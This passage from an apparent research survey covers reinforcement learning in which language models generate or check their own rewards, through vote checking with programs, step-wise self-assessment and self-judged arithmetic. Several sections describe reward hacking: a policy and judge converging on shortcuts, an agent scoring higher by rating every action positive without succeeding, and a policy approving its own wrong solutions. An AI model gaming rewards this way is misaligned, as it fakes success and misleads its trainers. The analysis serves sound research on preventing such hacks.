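The finished reward model did better than the changing one both times, which suggests that the updates helped mainly by producing a better reward model rather than by keeping it in step with the policy. However, the finished model had already learned from the responses of a similar policy, so it was also fairly up to date for the fresh one. The differences are small, and without the length adjustment the changing reward model scored 0.3 points higher for Qwen3.

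An external reward can also change without retraining. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps the reward model and adds a separate language model that looks for new reward hacks in the responses that training is reinforcing. The language model turns each hack into a written penalty, which a judge applies to later responses. In the three-round example, such a system might detect the empty checks and start penalizing them.

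Evidence from video generation also supports changing the reward during training. *CoRe* (2026), which is unrelated to the voting method CoRE, updates its reward model five to ten times for every update of the video generator and uses real videos as a standard. Under a fixed reward, the gap between the scores of generated and real videos grew during training, while under the updated reward it stayed near zero. The paper warns that a generated video can match a real one's score without matching its quality.

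### Tying the policy's judgement to outside evidence

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and its judge can settle on the same shortcut when they adapt only to each other. This danger is greatest when they are the same model, and training on votes alone can end in collapse. Several designs therefore keep the policy as judge but add outside evidence.

The 2025 report on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a self-critique reward for open-ended requests. The model compares its own responses using written criteria. Training also refines the model's ability to judge responses, using results from tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics and programming. For this to help with open-ended requests, a critic that gets better at recognising correct programs must also get better at judging essays.

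*CineEvolve* (2026), a system for generating multi-shot videos, does not need this transfer because one model both creates storyboards and criticizes them. After each round in which the model trains as a creator, an external teacher model diagnoses its newest storyboards. As a critic, the model then learns from those diagnoses, so it judges its own work by the teacher's standard.

#### Votes checked by a program

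In March 2026, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, added a check to TTRL's vote. A second language model turns the reasoning in each rollout into a short Python program. If the program's result matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets $\omega$ votes instead of one:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\mathbf 1\{a_i=a\},\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\omega&\text{if the program confirms }a_i\\1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

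Suppose eight rollouts answer 17 × 6, and five give 112, two give 102 and one gives 92. If the program confirms one of the two rollouts that give 102, then with $\omega=5$ that rollout counts as five votes, and 102 wins by six votes to five. The policy supplies the candidate answers and the basic votes, but the extra votes depend on running the code.

The checked vote beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains were usually a few points. On AIME 2024, Liao and colleagues also tested what happens when the policy writes the checking programs itself:

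| Policy | TTRL | Policy writes the checks | Separate model writes the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 39.8 | 40.0 |

The last two policies kept nearly all the benefit when no second model took part, so their benefit came from checking and not from a more knowledgeable helper. The small mathematics model kept less than a fifth of the benefit, perhaps because it is worse at writing programs. Running the code also mattered. When a separate checker only read the Qwen2.5-Math solutions without running code, accuracy was 18.3 per cent, about halfway between ordinary TTRL and the full method.

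The checks were right only about three quarters of the time. Extra votes worked better than discarding every unconfirmed rollout because discarding them would also have removed many right answers. With a very weak checker, the labels were less stable than those from an ordinary vote.

The largest gain was on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. Ordinary TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 per cent, while the checked vote raised it to 78.5. The checker translated each puzzle into formal constraints for a logic solver. If the translation is correct, the solver can find the answer by itself, so this reward is close to an answer key.

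#### Step-by-step assessments of the policy's own progress

An agent that shops on a website or tidies a simulated house usually learns only at the end whether it has succeeded. In April 2026, a different group, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, had the agent assess its progress before each action. Their method, Self-Guide, turns the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" into rewards of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 and adds them to the environment's reward:

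$$R=R_{\text{env}}+\lambda\sum_{t}r_t$$

The step rewards $r_t$ are the policy's own, and the environment decides whether the task succeeded. The weight $\lambda$ stays at zero for the first 40 training steps, rises to 1 by step 50, and falls back to zero between steps 70 and 80. Results for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, show how much this schedule matters:

| Training | Tasks completed |
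|---|---|
| Environment's reward only | 32.0% |
| Agent also writes assessments, with no reward for them | 49.2% |
| Assessments count as reward from the start | 39.7% |
| They count from step 40 until the end | 53.2% |
| They count from step 40 and fade out by step 80 | 56.3% |

Of the 24-point improvement, 17 points came from writing an assessment before acting, not from the reward. Using the assessments as a reward from the start, while the policy was still a poor judge, did harm, but introducing that reward later helped.

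Self-generated rewards need to fade out because, if they keep their full weight, an agent can earn more by failing than by succeeding. WebShop allows 15 actions, so at 0.1 per positive rating, an agent could earn 1.5 by rating every action positive and never buying the right product. If success is worth 1, an agent that succeeds in three actions and rates each one positive earns only 1.3. The environment's reward limits this only if it is large enough to outweigh the self-generated rewards.

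The policy became a better judge of its progress during training. The researchers took the policy from training step 40 and gave it assessments that the policy had produced at different steps. It completed 18 per cent of tasks with assessments from step 10, 25 per cent with those from step 40 and 27 per cent with those from step 80. This is more direct evidence than TTRL's rising votes, because the policy that acted stayed the same.

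They also tried assessments from a model that had learned from the larger Qwen3-32B before reinforcement learning began. Training became unstable, and they conclude that the policy and its reward must improve together. But this model had learned from a fixed set of old attempts, so the experiment compares out-of-date external assessments with up-to-date internal ones. A fairer comparison would use a teacher that keeps assessing the agent's latest attempts, as the one in *CineEvolve* does.

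#### Checking one's own arithmetic

He and colleagues tested self-judging on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding an expression that works can take many attempts, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. The policy wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt asking whether that solution was correct. Its answer was used as the reward.

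Reward accuracy fell until around step 200, as the policy found solutions that it wrongly approved. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising. Both models ended with higher accuracy on new puzzles than copies trained with a confidence reward.

He et al. classify this as an external reward because the rules of arithmetic do not change as the policy learns. But the policy still produces every verdict itself, and no program corrects those verdicts during training. The external part is the task, which is easier to check than to solve.

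The recovery in reward accuracy is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. If a judge approved every solution, its accuracy would equal the share of correct solutions, so its accuracy would rise as the policy improved even if its judgement did not improve. The rising true reward is better evidence, because a judge that approved everything would give every rollout the same reward, and the policy could not learn from that. At least some of the policy's verdicts therefore probably separated right solutions from wrong ones.

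The policy also had to be able to follow the checking instructions. The smaller base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts tested. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent.
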